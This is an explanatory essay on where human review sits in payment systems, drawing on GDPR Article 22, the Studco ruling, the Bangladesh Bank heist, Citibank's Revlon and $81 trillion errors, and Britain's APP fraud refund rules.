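The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), partly resembles the Midwestern system of 1971, in which a computer could approve a purchase but only a person could refuse it. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Declining an order for shoes is probably not significant enough, since the customer can pay another way or go to another shop, but freezing somebody's bank account because of a fraud score might well be.

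The exceptions are large. A company may use fully automatic decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if another law authorises them. The preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law might authorise them. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. In practice, this means a reviewer sees a refusal only after it has been made, and only if the customer objects.

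The 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities require that human involvement be meaningful and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who approved whatever the software recommended would not meet that standard, however many decisions the clerk handled.

The European Court of Justice dealt with another way around Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the agency could have argued that it only supplied a number, and the lender could not have explained how the agency calculated it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks.

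The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats fraud detection more leniently than lending. It lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the makers must design it to allow effective human oversight. The same entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, even though a mistake by either kind of system could leave a customer without money.

Speed is an obvious argument for the exception, but the Act does not require a person to approve each decision of a high-risk system. It requires that people be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it. A bank could do this for fraud scoring too, even though people could not review every payment while the shopper waited. Stearns notes that Visa told the public its network handled 6,800 authorisations a second at an average peak in February 2007. The exception does not remove the rights in Article 22, so a customer whose account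 has been frozen may be entitled to have a person reconsider the decision, even though the Act did not require the bank to have anyone oversee the software that made it.

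## Wire transfers and settlement: payments that become final before anyone looks

A cardholder who finds a false charge on a statement can usually get the money back, but a company that wires money to a thief often can't. A wire transfer is an electronic order from one bank to another to pay somebody, and banks use it mainly for large sums. BIS's *Real-Time Gross Settlement Systems* (1997), a report by a committee of central banks, puts the average transfer in 1995 at 2.9 million dollars on Fedwire and 6.1 million on CHIPS, a private network in New York.

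Payments of that size should be worth having a person review. At the rates assumed earlier for cheques, a 25-cent review of an average Fedwire transfer would save 145 dollars. Even if thieves forged only one order in a million, it would save 1.45 dollars. The cost of review therefore explains less about wires than it did about small cheques. It matters more how long a payment can wait and who bears the loss if it goes to the wrong person.

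### Three banks and two ways to settle

In net settlement, the system adds up what each bank has sent and received, usually over a day, and the banks pay only the differences. In gross settlement, each payment settles separately. Real-time gross settlement does this continuously, so a payment can become final moments after the bank sends it.

Suppose that on one day Bank A sends 100 million dollars to Bank B, B sends 90 million to Bank C, and C sends 80 million to A.

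| Bank | Sends | Receives | Net position | Net position without A's payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 80 million | −20 million | (failed) |
| B | 90 million | 100 million | +10 million | −90 million |
| C | 80 million | 90 million | +10 million | +90 million |

Under net settlement, A pays in 20 million dollars at the end of the day, and B and C take out 10 million each. The three banks have completed 270 million dollars of payments by moving only 20 million.

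The last column shows what can happen if A fails that afternoon. Some systems would delete every payment to or from A and recalculate the positions, which BIS calls unwinding. B was expecting to receive 10 million dollars and now has to find 90 million before the evening. If B has already let a customer spend the 100 million from A, it may not get that money back.

Under gross settlement, A needs 100 million dollars in its account at the central bank before its payment can go through. B can then use 90 million of this to pay C, and C can use 80 million of that to pay A. At the end of the day A is 20 million down and B and C are each 10 million up, as before, but the banks needed 100 million dollars in ready money instead of 20 million. If B's payment had come first, B would have had to wait or borrow from the central bank. The advantage of gross settlement is that if A fails in the afternoon,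 the payments it made in the morning stand.

Now suppose that A does not fail, but at two o'clock one of its clerks discovers that the 100-million-dollar order sent at ten was a forgery. If the net system settles at five, the payment will not be final for another three hours. In the gross system, it became final just after ten, so the clerk is almost four hours too late.

Those extra hours were less useful to a reviewer than they seem. The IMF (1996) describes payments under net settlement as provisional until the end of the day, in the sense that a bank's failure can undo them, but the sender can't necessarily do so. BIS adds that receiving banks might credit their customers before settlement, because customers wanted fast service, and that some systems' rules made that credit irrevocable. A forger could therefore have spent the money before the end of the day under either method, so the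 safest time to review a wire is before it leaves the sender's bank.

### Why central banks wanted less delay

At 3:30 p.m. on 26 June 1974, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that traded heavily in foreign currency. Some of its trading partners had already paid it German marks that day and were still waiting for dollars, because New York had only just opened. The bank that handled Herstatt's dollars in New York stopped all payments from Herstatt's account. *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002) gives an estimate of 200 million dollars for Herstatt's unsettled trades.

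Other New York banks then refused to send payments, for themselves or their customers, until they had confirmed that the money due to them had arrived. This check was sensible for each bank, but every payment a bank held back left another bank short. Over the next three days, the amount passing through New York's net settlement system fell by an estimated 60 percent. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes a similar chain reaction across several countries as banks delayed paying one another.

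A central bank therefore had reason to see an unsettled payment as a danger, even if someone was using the delay to check it. Until settlement, the payment is a debt that one bank owes another, and either could fail. BIS explains that the risk that one failure will cause others grows with the size of these debts and how long they remain unpaid. Reducing that risk was the main reason many central banks adopted real-time gross settlement.

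The shift to gross settlement took decades. Fedwire, a gross system, dates from 1918. Sweden started one in 1986 and Switzerland in 1987, and Britain converted its main system in April 1996. By March 1997, nine of the eleven countries in the Group of Ten had a gross system, but the IMF (1997) reported that June that end-of-day net settlement still predominated in most of the major industrial countries. BIS's later report *New developments in large-value payment systems* attributes the shift of the 1990s to both better information technology and central banks' efforts to reduce risk.

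Currency trades took longer because each involves payments in two countries. In a 1995 survey, central banks found that a bank commonly waited at least one or two business days between losing the power to cancel its own payment and receiving the other currency for good. The bank could then need another day or two to confirm that the money had arrived. A group of large banks set up CLS Bank to solve this problem. It opened in September 2002, 28 years after Herstatt failed, and settles both sides of a trade at the same moment, so neither happens without the other.

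The CLS timetable, as Galati describes it, left little room for enquiries. Banks normally submitted their trades by midnight, Central European time, received a payment schedule at 6:30 a.m., and paid between 7 a.m. and noon, with strict hourly deadlines. An employee could check a trade before midnight, but a bank that held back a payment in the morning to investigate it risked missing a deadline. Many trades still settle outside such arrangements. Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk* reports a BIS finding that only about a third of transactions fully eliminate Herstatt risk.

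The central banks' argument concerned bank failures and did not address forged orders. Under gross settlement, a bank can still read an order before sending it. But holding orders for hours brings back some of the delay the system was designed to remove, and the bank's customers may be relying on the money to complete other deals that day.

### The Bank of New York in 1985

Faster settlement did not protect banks from failures in their own software. The Bank of New York acted as an intermediary in the market for US government securities. It received securities, paid for them, and passed them on to buyers, who paid it in turn. On 21 November 1985, a software failure left the bank unable to redeliver securities it had already paid for, so it could not collect from the buyers (Ennis and Price 2015, *Discount Window Lending*).

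The bank was overdrawn by 30 billion dollars at one point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it a then-record 22.6 billion dollars to cover what remained of the overdraft overnight. The undelivered securities served as collateral, which made the loan safer than its size suggests. RealClearMarkets' *There's Much More Going On Than You've Been Led to Believe* (2021), an opinion column, cites testimony by the New York Fed's president that the Fed halted the bank's securities transfers for about an hour and a half the next morning. This gave the bank time to fix the problem and start collecting payment.

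Reviewing individual payments would probably not have revealed the fault, because the securities were genuine and the bank owed the money for them. Only the growing overdraft showed that something was wrong, and the useful control was the power to stop the whole flow of payments rather than to review a particular one. A clerk who misplaces a delivery usually holds up only that delivery, whereas this software failure left the bank billions of dollars short within a day. The Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986), announced the following May, covered very large loans made necessary by computer breakdowns.

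### The cost of a repair

Banks still had a strong reason to automate. Straight-through processing means handling a payment from order to settlement with no manual step. It fails when, for example, an account number is missing a digit or a bank's code is in the wrong place. An employee must then open the order, work out what the sender meant, perhaps contact the other bank, and correct the mistake. A second employee may have to approve the correction.

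In an invented example, processing a payment automatically costs 10 cents, and repairing one by hand takes twelve minutes at 30 dollars an hour, which adds 6 dollars. If 5 payments in 100 need repair, the average cost is 40 cents (0.10 + 0.05 × 6), and repairs account for three quarters of it. Reducing repairs to 2 in 100 would save 18 cents a payment, compared with 5 cents from halving the cost of automatic processing.

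A manager trying to save money would therefore try to reduce the number of exceptions, either by making senders fill in their orders correctly or by no longer treating a particular discrepancy as an exception. American law allows banks to do the latter when the name on a payment doesn't match the account.

### Two rules that let a bank rely on the machine

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US jurisdiction has enacted, governs wire transfers and many other electronic payments by businesses. One of its rules covers orders that the customer never gave. A bank and its customer may agree on a security procedure. D.C. Code's *Security procedure* defines the term to include codes, encryption and callbacks, in which the bank contacts the customer to confirm an order. Comparing a signature with a specimen does not qualify by itself.

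Under the Code of Virginia's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. *Price v. Neal* had taken the opposite position for cheques, making the bank bear the loss from a forged signature. A wire customer can still recover the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own people, systems or information. But under the N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, if the thief did get in that way, it does not matter whether the customer was at fault. If a thief steals the codes from a company's laptop, the company will normally bear the loss, however carefully it guarded them.

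The rule protects a bank whose software checks a code and whose employees never see the order. It can also preserve human review if the agreed procedure includes a callback by a person. But according to the official comment, which LegalFix reproduces, a procedure that a bank follows unilaterally is not a security procedure, so an extra check that the bank adds on its own does little to help it under this rule.

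The other rule concerns payments sent to the wrong account. Under the D.C. Code section *Misdescription of beneficiary*, a bank that receives an order may pay the account number on it even if the name belongs to someone else, unless the bank knows of the mismatch. It has no duty to check that the name and number match. The drafters observed that banks credited accounts by number "without human reading of the payment order itself", and thought that a duty to compare names would destroy the benefits of automation. Clements (2019), a lawyer writing for bankers, describes the rule as an incentive to automate, though it also covers banks that process orders by hand.

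The law's drafters acknowledged that when the name and number on a payment order conflict, the number is nearly always wrong. A sender knows whom it wants to pay but may not know whose account a number belongs to. The law still allows banks to rely on the number, the less trustworthy part of the order, because a computer can use it to find the account.

In the drafters' example, a thief poses as Doe, a shareholder in a mutual fund, and asks the fund to wire the proceeds of Doe's shares to what the thief says is Doe's account. The account belongs to Roe, an honest gem dealer, who receives the money and gives the thief gems in return. If Roe's bank did not know that the name and account number identified different people, the fund bears the loss, provided that its own bank had notified it that banks may pay by number. A single signed statement is enough to prove that the fund was notified.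 Without that notice, the fund's bank bears the loss. If Roe's bank knew about the mismatch and paid anyway, Roe's bank bears the loss. Whether the fund was careless makes no difference.

### Studco and the unread warnings

In 2018 Studco Building Systems, a New York steel fabricator, received emails that seemed to come from its Ohio supplier, Olympic Steel. The emails asked Studco to send future payments to a new account at 1st Advantage, a Virginia credit union. Studco did not call Olympic to confirm. It sent four payments totaling more than $550,000 through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network for bulk electronic payments that was subject to the same rule. According to *Brief in Opposition* (Bredehoft and Pratt, 2025), which was written for the credit union, the account belonged to a woman who thought she was working for a real estate company. She withdrew the money and sent it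 abroad.

The credit union's software had flagged the problem with the warning "Tape name does not contain file last name TAYLOR", according to *The More You Know Can Hurt You*, the law firm Katten's account of the case. But the software produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day without alerting anyone, and the credit union did not routinely read the reports. After a trial without a jury, the district court ordered the credit union to pay Studco $558,868.71 plus legal costs because it had not acted in a commercially reasonable way or used ordinary care.

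The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this on 26 March 2025, according to its order correcting the opinion, *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025). It held that a bank must actually know about the mismatch, not merely have been able to discover it through diligence, so a warning in an unread report was not enough.

Studco's lawyers, Eldridge, Patel and Jaworski (2025), argued in *Reply Brief for Petitioner* that people at the credit union had seen many warning signs, counting at least 33 reviews of the account and 12 highly suspicious meetings in person. Judge Wynn, who agreed with the result, thought a court could infer that an employee had learned of the mismatch before the last two payments, while investigating an alert about money being sent abroad. But he concluded that the statute gave Studco no claim against 1st Advantage, as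 opposed to its own bank or whoever received the money. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the decision stands (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025).

Studco also cited two earlier rulings in which another appeals court had considered whether banks used due diligence. But that standard would not necessarily have made banks read names. The banks won both cases, and in one the court held that a system that ignored mismatched names was a reasonable routine because the statute allowed it.

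### What reading the names would be worth

If the credit union received 1,000 warnings a day and paid staff 30 dollars an hour to spend a minute on each, the reviews would cost 500 dollars a day, or 125,000 dollars over 250 working days. Preventing one loss the size of Studco's would pay for more than four years of this work. The credit union said a warning appeared only after it had accepted the deposit, so reading the first one might have been too late to stop that payment but could have prevented the later ones.

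The credit union itself has no such reason to read the name. If it does not know of a mismatch, its share of the loss (*s* in the formula for cheques) is zero, so no payment is large enough to justify the cost of reading. Reading can even increase its risk, because an employee who notices a mismatch and lets the payment through may give the credit union the knowledge that makes it liable. For this reason, Katten advises banks to make sure that their review processes do not "tip into 'actual knowledge'".

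An employee who notices a mismatch and rejects the payment does not create that liability. The risk comes from careless review, such as when someone opens a thousand warnings a day and clicks past the one that matters. A bank could reasonably decide that it is safer not to check names at all than to check them carelessly. It still has other reasons to watch its accounts, including sanctions rules and its reputation, and the credit union did investigate some of the suspicious activity in this account.

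Bredehoft and Pratt argue that a duty to review every mismatch by hand would bring the economy "to a screeching halt". Most mismatches are trivial, and the software would issue a warning even if an order gave a customer's surname first. There is also a good argument for leaving the loss with Studco, which could have prevented it with one telephone call. But only the credit union could see that the account, supposedly a steel company's, was in the name of Taylor. Software could ignore reversed names and pass the other mismatches to an employee before the bank accepted the money. Some countries later required banks to compare names before sending a payment. A bank protected by the American rule would have to pay for such a system itself, while most of the savings would go to other banks' customers.

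## Errors and thefts that passed human checkers, or were caught by them

Nobody at Studco's credit union read the warnings, so that case is little evidence of how well people review payments when they look. In February 2016, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held most of a batch of forged payment orders, but only after the bank had paid five of them. In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank wire that sent a company's lenders about $900 million by mistake. In April 2024, two employees of Citigroup, Citibank's parent, missed a mistaken credit of $81 trillion that a third employee caught.

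### The forged orders on Bangladesh Bank's account

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept about a billion dollars in an account at the New York Fed. On Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves sent orders to pay out nearly all of it. The orders came through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, and passed its authentication, so they seemed genuine. It was evening in Dhaka, at the start of the weekend, and most of the bank's staff had gone home.

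The Reuters reporters Das and Spicer reconstructed what happened in New York. The first order, for 20 million dollars to an account in Sri Lanka, arrived just after 9:55 a.m. Another 34 followed over the next four hours, bringing the total to 951 million dollars. In its later legal complaint, the bank counted 36 orders in this first batch. The New York Fed rejected them all because they did not name the correspondent banks that would pass the money on. The thieves corrected the format and sent the orders again, and five, worth 101 million dollars, went through automatically.

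The forged orders would have looked very strange to anyone who compared them with the account's history. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, so the 35 forged ones were about a month's worth. None of the 285 had been to an individual, but most of the forged ones were. Only about ten people processed such orders, and they sometimes reviewed hundreds in a day. They looked mainly for formatting errors, failed authentication, sanctions violations and money laundering. The New York Fed's general counsel, in a letter quoted in *Bangladesh reserve heist*, wrote that the Fed's procedures "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer". An attentive reviewer could therefore have followed instructions and still let a forged order through.

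A coincidence helped save most of the money. Many of the orders were for a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the New York Fed said it blocked 30 orders because they were flagged for sanctions review, and suspected fraud only afterwards.

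That explanation is incomplete, because four of the five paid orders also contained the word Jupiter. Das and Spicer's sources say the name alarmed staff on Friday, when they went through the orders by hand. The New York Fed usually looked for odd patterns the day after a payment, so staff could hold unpaid orders that contained the name but were too late to stop those already paid. It still isn't clear why those four orders went through on Thursday while 30 similar ones did not.

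On Thursday evening the reviewers in New York messaged Bangladesh Bank about 12 of the orders, noting that the payees were individuals, but it was nearly four in the morning in Dhaka. On Friday they asked about the 30 unpaid orders and four of the paid ones. None of these messages got through, and nobody in New York tried another way of reaching the bank.

In Dhaka, the official on duty on Friday noticed that the usual SWIFT confirmations had not printed. The printer had broken down before, so he asked colleagues to fix it and left after about 45 minutes. Staff finally printed the messages at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday and saw that something was badly wrong. They emailed, telephoned and faxed the New York Fed, but used contact details that it monitored only on weekdays. On Monday evening, four days after the theft began, the New York Fed told them that it had alerted the other banks.

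Bangladesh Bank recovered the 20 million dollars sent to Sri Lanka because the payment order misspelled "foundation" in the payee's name as "fundation". The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the misspelling led Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and a Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh Bank. A spelling mistake is weak evidence of forgery, since honest clerks make them too, but it gave the banks a reason to check with the sender.

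The other four payments, for 6, 20, 25 and 30 million dollars, reached accounts under false names at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila. In *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation*, Judge Schofield (2020) described Bangladesh Bank's allegations about what happened next, which she accepted as true only for the purpose of her ruling. On Friday evening RCBC put a hold on accounts that had received some of the money. A senior manager's team asked the branch manager about the transactions. The branch manager said they were expected and were for wealthy clients, and the team had the hold lifted after 45 minutes.

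RCBC did not read Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop payment until 9:11 on Tuesday morning, after a holiday weekend. About $58 million was then still in the original four accounts. Employees moved nearly all of it out between 10:24 and 11:37, and when the bank froze the accounts at 3:31 p.m., they held about $10,000. RCBC denies being part of a conspiracy. If the allegations are true, people at RCBC had a warning and the power to act on it. Friday's review had failed because the reviewers relied on the branch manager, whose branch had opened the accounts.

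### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank administered a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send the lenders about 7.8 million dollars in interest. Its loan software could not easily pay only the interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

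To do this, they had to tick three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the internal account beside each one. The contractor who prepared the payment filled in only "principal", which sounds like the right box. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed that the principal would stay inside the bank. The software warned that money was about to leave, but did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to stop.

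Citibank called this procedure "six eyes", for the three people involved. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2021), Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case that followed, contrasted the rigorous check on wires with the weak controls on payment notices, which tell lenders what to expect. The notices mentioned only the interest, so a lender who compared the notice with the payment could have seen that they differed.

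Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Choate (2022), another law firm, reports that some lenders returned about 385 million dollars, while fund managers acting for others refused to return more than 500 million. The fund managers said that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed and, according to Lincoln Daily News, that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake. The bank's reputation for careful checking thus gave them an excuse not to question the payment.

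In February 2021 Furman ruled for the fund managers under New York's discharge-for-value rule, which lets a creditor keep money it is owed, even if it was paid by mistake, provided the creditor did not cause the mistake or know about it. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned his judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). Judge Leval pointed out that Citibank had paid three years before the loan was due, so the lenders had no right to the principal yet. The decision covered 504 million dollars, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. By then Citibank had been without the money for more than two years, and Revlon had filed for bankruptcy.

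### The 81-trillion-dollar credit

The 2024 mistake was much larger but did not last long. Citigroup meant to credit $280 to a customer's account but entered $81 trillion, more than thirty times the bank's total assets. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, says that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day.

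According to Fortune (2025), a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank told Entrepreneur that so large a payment would not have gone through anyway (*Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*). That is plausible, since no bank could have funded it, but a mistaken payment of $81 million would not have been too large to fund.

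The checker who approved "81 trillion" probably didn't read the amount carefully. They may have read the account details and skimmed the amount, or approved the item without reading it. Either would make this weaker evidence about the limits of human judgement than the Revlon payment, where the approvers looked at the entry and misunderstood it.

### Why three approvers can be little better than one

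The reviewers in these cases had very different information and powers.

| Reviewer | What the person saw | Which items | Timing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff, 2016 | Flagged orders, then the whole batch | Mostly exceptions | Before payment for 30 orders, after it for five | Hold an unpaid order; ask the sender |
| Banks handling the Sri Lankan payment, 2016 | A misspelt payee | One odd order | Before the money reached the payee | Ask the sender; return the money |
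| Citibank's three approvers, 2020 | The same entry on the same screen | Each payment of this kind | Before payment | Refuse |
| Citigroup's payments employee and checker, 2024 | The entry | The transaction assigned to them | Before posting | Correct or refuse |
| Citigroup's third employee, 2024 | Account balances | The effect of many entries | After posting, before money left | Raise the alarm so the bank could reverse it |

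The second and third approvals at Citibank added very little because the approvers shared the same mistaken idea of what the boxes did. By the usual measures, they were in the best position to catch the error, since they all looked at the payment before it was final and any of them could have refused it.

Suppose that each of three approvers misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one error in a thousand (0.1<sup>3</sup>) will get past all three.

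Now suppose that half of each person's misses come from a misunderstanding that all three share. Then 5 errors in 100 get past everyone. Each approver misses about 5.3 percent of the other 95, so the chance that an error gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0501.

That is about fifty times the first figure, even though each approver is as accurate as before. A fourth approver with the same misunderstanding would make almost no difference. A person who checked something else and caught 80 percent of the remaining errors would reduce the total to 1 in 100.

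Citigroup's third employee checked account balances, which doesn't require understanding the entry screen or even knowing which payment is wrong. This check works best for enormous errors. If the bank had credited 2,800 dollars instead of 280, the balances would probably have looked normal.

The New York reviewers also caught the theft by checking something other than authentication, which the orders had already passed. They were looking for sanctions violations and noticed other oddities in the orders. This is an argument for sending some payments to people for reasons unrelated to the fraud rules, as random sampling does. The Jupiter match in effect selected these orders by chance, which was very lucky.

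Approvers can also weaken one another by assuming that somebody else has done the real check. The New York Fed said that its clients and SWIFT were primarily responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers. In the 2024 case, the first employee knew that a checker would follow, and the checker knew that somebody had already prepared the entry. It is unknown whether either relied on the other, but a bank can reduce the temptation by giving each person something different to check. At Citibank, the final approver could have calculated separately how much money should leave the bank and compared that with the total going out.

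### The size of the error and the size of the loss

The 81-trillion-dollar error was a million times as large as the 81 million dollars that disappeared in Manila, but Citigroup lost no money because the credit was still inside the bank and could be reversed. The Bangladeshi money had gone through other banks into casinos before anyone froze the accounts, and most of it is still missing.

The Revlon payment was in between. The wire was final, so Citibank needed the recipients' consent or a court order to get the money back, but it knew which companies had the money and they could afford to return it. A reviewer who catches a mistake the next morning may therefore save all of the money, part of it after a long lawsuit, or none of it, depending on where it has gone.

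Where a bank should put its reviewers depends partly on how long a transaction can be reversed. If an internal entry can be reversed for several hours, one good check of the balances that evening may be more useful than three approvals beforehand, but that check would come too late for a wire to a stranger.

### The mistakes that never become news

Newspapers and courts seldom hear about a payment that a checker stopped, so these cases don't show that human checkers are useless. Suppose that ten bad payments get past a bank's checkers in a year. The checkers would be excellent if they had stopped another 990 and terrible if they had stopped only one, but the bank would have the same ten failures to explain either way.

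*Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that, by Citigroup's own count, the bank had ten near misses of at least a billion dollars each in one year. Outsiders had not known that such errors were so common, and they learned of the 81-trillion-dollar one only ten months later, from a newspaper. But if the other nine were also posted, the count leaves out every error that the first checkers caught. The published cases can show how a check fails, but not how often it fails or whether removing it would save money.

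### What the banks changed

The New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for about 250 account holders, mostly central banks, according to Das and Spicer. The hotline gives anyone who spots a forged order somebody to call, though it doesn't make forged orders easier to spot. It might have helped in 2016, because Bangladesh Bank found the theft on Saturday and most of the stolen money was still in the accounts that first received it on Tuesday morning. SWIFT also planned a programme to improve security and asked banks to share more information.

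The courts have added little so far. Schofield dismissed Bangladesh Bank's federal racketeering claim in 2020. Judge Masley of New York's state court let a separate suit against RCBC go ahead in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), and in April 2026 she was still ruling on which documents in that case to seal (Masley, 2026). Investigators in Dhaka have yet to deliver their report in the criminal case. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported the hundredth postponement in November.

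After the Revlon trial, Furman suggested that banks adopt clear standards for payment notices. Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021) explains that if a notice always arrived a set time before the money, a payment that did not match its notice would stand out as a mistake. The recipient could then act as a reviewer, though a recipient who hopes to keep the money would be a less reliable one.

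Citigroup chose to rely less on people. American Banker reports that its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. CNBC's *Another 'near miss'* (2025) says the bank reported the 2024 error to two federal regulators. After that error, the bank again spoke of eliminating manual processes.

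There is a good case for some of that automation. Software that could pay interest without processing it as a repayment of the loan would have removed the need for the three boxes, and a simple limit would have rejected 81 trillion dollars before either employee saw it. A bank could make both changes without giving up a check that works. But the person who noticed the wrong balances in 2024 was also doing manual work, and a bank that tried to eliminate all manual work could lose that check too.

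## Where checks were put back

Citigroup responded to its errors by planning to reduce manual work. Meanwhile, British banks were adding staff to talk to customers about suspicious payments, in order to stop a type of fraud that checks on signatures and passwords cannot catch. In October 2024, the banks also gained a legal power to hold such payments for days.

An instant payment reaches the recipient's account within seconds, at any hour. Before Britain's system, Faster Payments, opened in 2008, a transfer between two British banks usually took three working days. A thief who receives an instant payment can move it through several other accounts before the victim notices. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that sending banks recovered only 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for a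 refund.

In a typical scam, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account, which the thief controls. Other victims pay for a car or invest in a fund that doesn't exist. In Britain this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the account holder authorises the payment. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts about 248,000 cases and £576.4 million in losses in 2025.

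A signature, a password and the security procedure in American wire law all help to show whether an order came from the customer. In this scam the customer did send the order, so even a perfect test would let the payment through. The bank needs to know whether the customer is mistaken about who will get the money or what it is for, and the order may give no sign of that. Asking the customer may not help either. A customer can recognise a forged cheque on a statement, but the victim of a scam believes the payment is genuine and will often confirm it.

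### Matching names

Britain's largest banking groups began introducing an automatic name check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Software compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, and warns the customer if the two differ. Article 4A lets American banks skip this comparison.

The check helps most when a customer means to pay a real person or company and a thief substitutes another account, as happened to Studco. According to UK Finance, these scams fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Better fraud software and public warnings may explain part of the fall.

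Matching names does little against a seller or investment adviser who gives the correct account name and then keeps the money. Losses from such scams rose 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each, and the first were usually small, so they looked ordinary. Some of these frauds began years before the victims reported them, so the rise doesn't show exactly when thieves changed their methods.

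### Moving the loss to the banks

Until October 2024, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on which bank they used. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost to these scams. Other firms refunded 17 percent, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing, although it had opened the account the thief was using and could see the money arrive and leave.

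Since 7 October 2024, the sending bank has had to refund victims whose claims qualify, normally within five business days, and the receiving bank has had to pay half. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money to another British account. It excludes foreign payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. A bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was not careful enough, but it cannot do either if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam much harder to resist.

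Refunds are compulsory only up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator first set the limit at £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The lower limit still covers more than 99 percent of qualifying claims. Seers of Reuters noted in 2026 that Britain was still the only country to make refunds for this kind of fraud compulsory.

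The table shows how the rule changes who pays for a £10,000 scam. The first two rows use the average refund rates for 2023, and the last is for a claim that qualifies and from which the bank deducts nothing.

| Case | Sending bank pays | Receiving bank pays | Customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, sending bank in the code | £6,800 | £0 | £3,200 |
| Before, sending bank outside the code | £1,700 | £0 | £8,300 |
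| After, any bank | £5,000 | £5,000 | £0 |

In the formula for cheques, a bank has more reason to check when it bears a larger share of the loss. If banks behave this way, most new checks should have appeared at receiving banks and at sending banks outside the code. A typical code member had, if anything, slightly less to lose than before on a scam payment it sent.

The banks' actions mostly fit this prediction. Frontier Economics found that banks in the code had usually refined their existing controls on outgoing payments, and that the rule most clearly changed how they handled incoming payments. Firms outside the code more often built new controls. At one of them, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the expected refunds, and the firm then added software, warnings and a way to hold risky payments.

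Fraud also fell most where it had been most common. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to all the money they received, cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some did not cut theirs at all. This is weaker evidence that the rule reduced fraud than it looks, because firms with unusually high rates in one year tend to have lower ones later even if nothing changes. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The firms' own accounts of why they spent the money are therefore important evidence of the rule's effect.

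### Whether losses fell

UK Finance's figures for all APP fraud give little sign of success.

| Year | Lost | Returned to victims | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7 million | £174.7 million | 42% |
| 2021 | £583.2 million | £257.7 million | 44% |
| 2022 | £485.2 million | £285.6 million | 59% |
| 2023 | £459.7 million | £287.3 million | 62% |
| 2024 | £484.0 million | £271.7 million | 56% |
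| 2025 | £576.4 million | £354.3 million | 61% |

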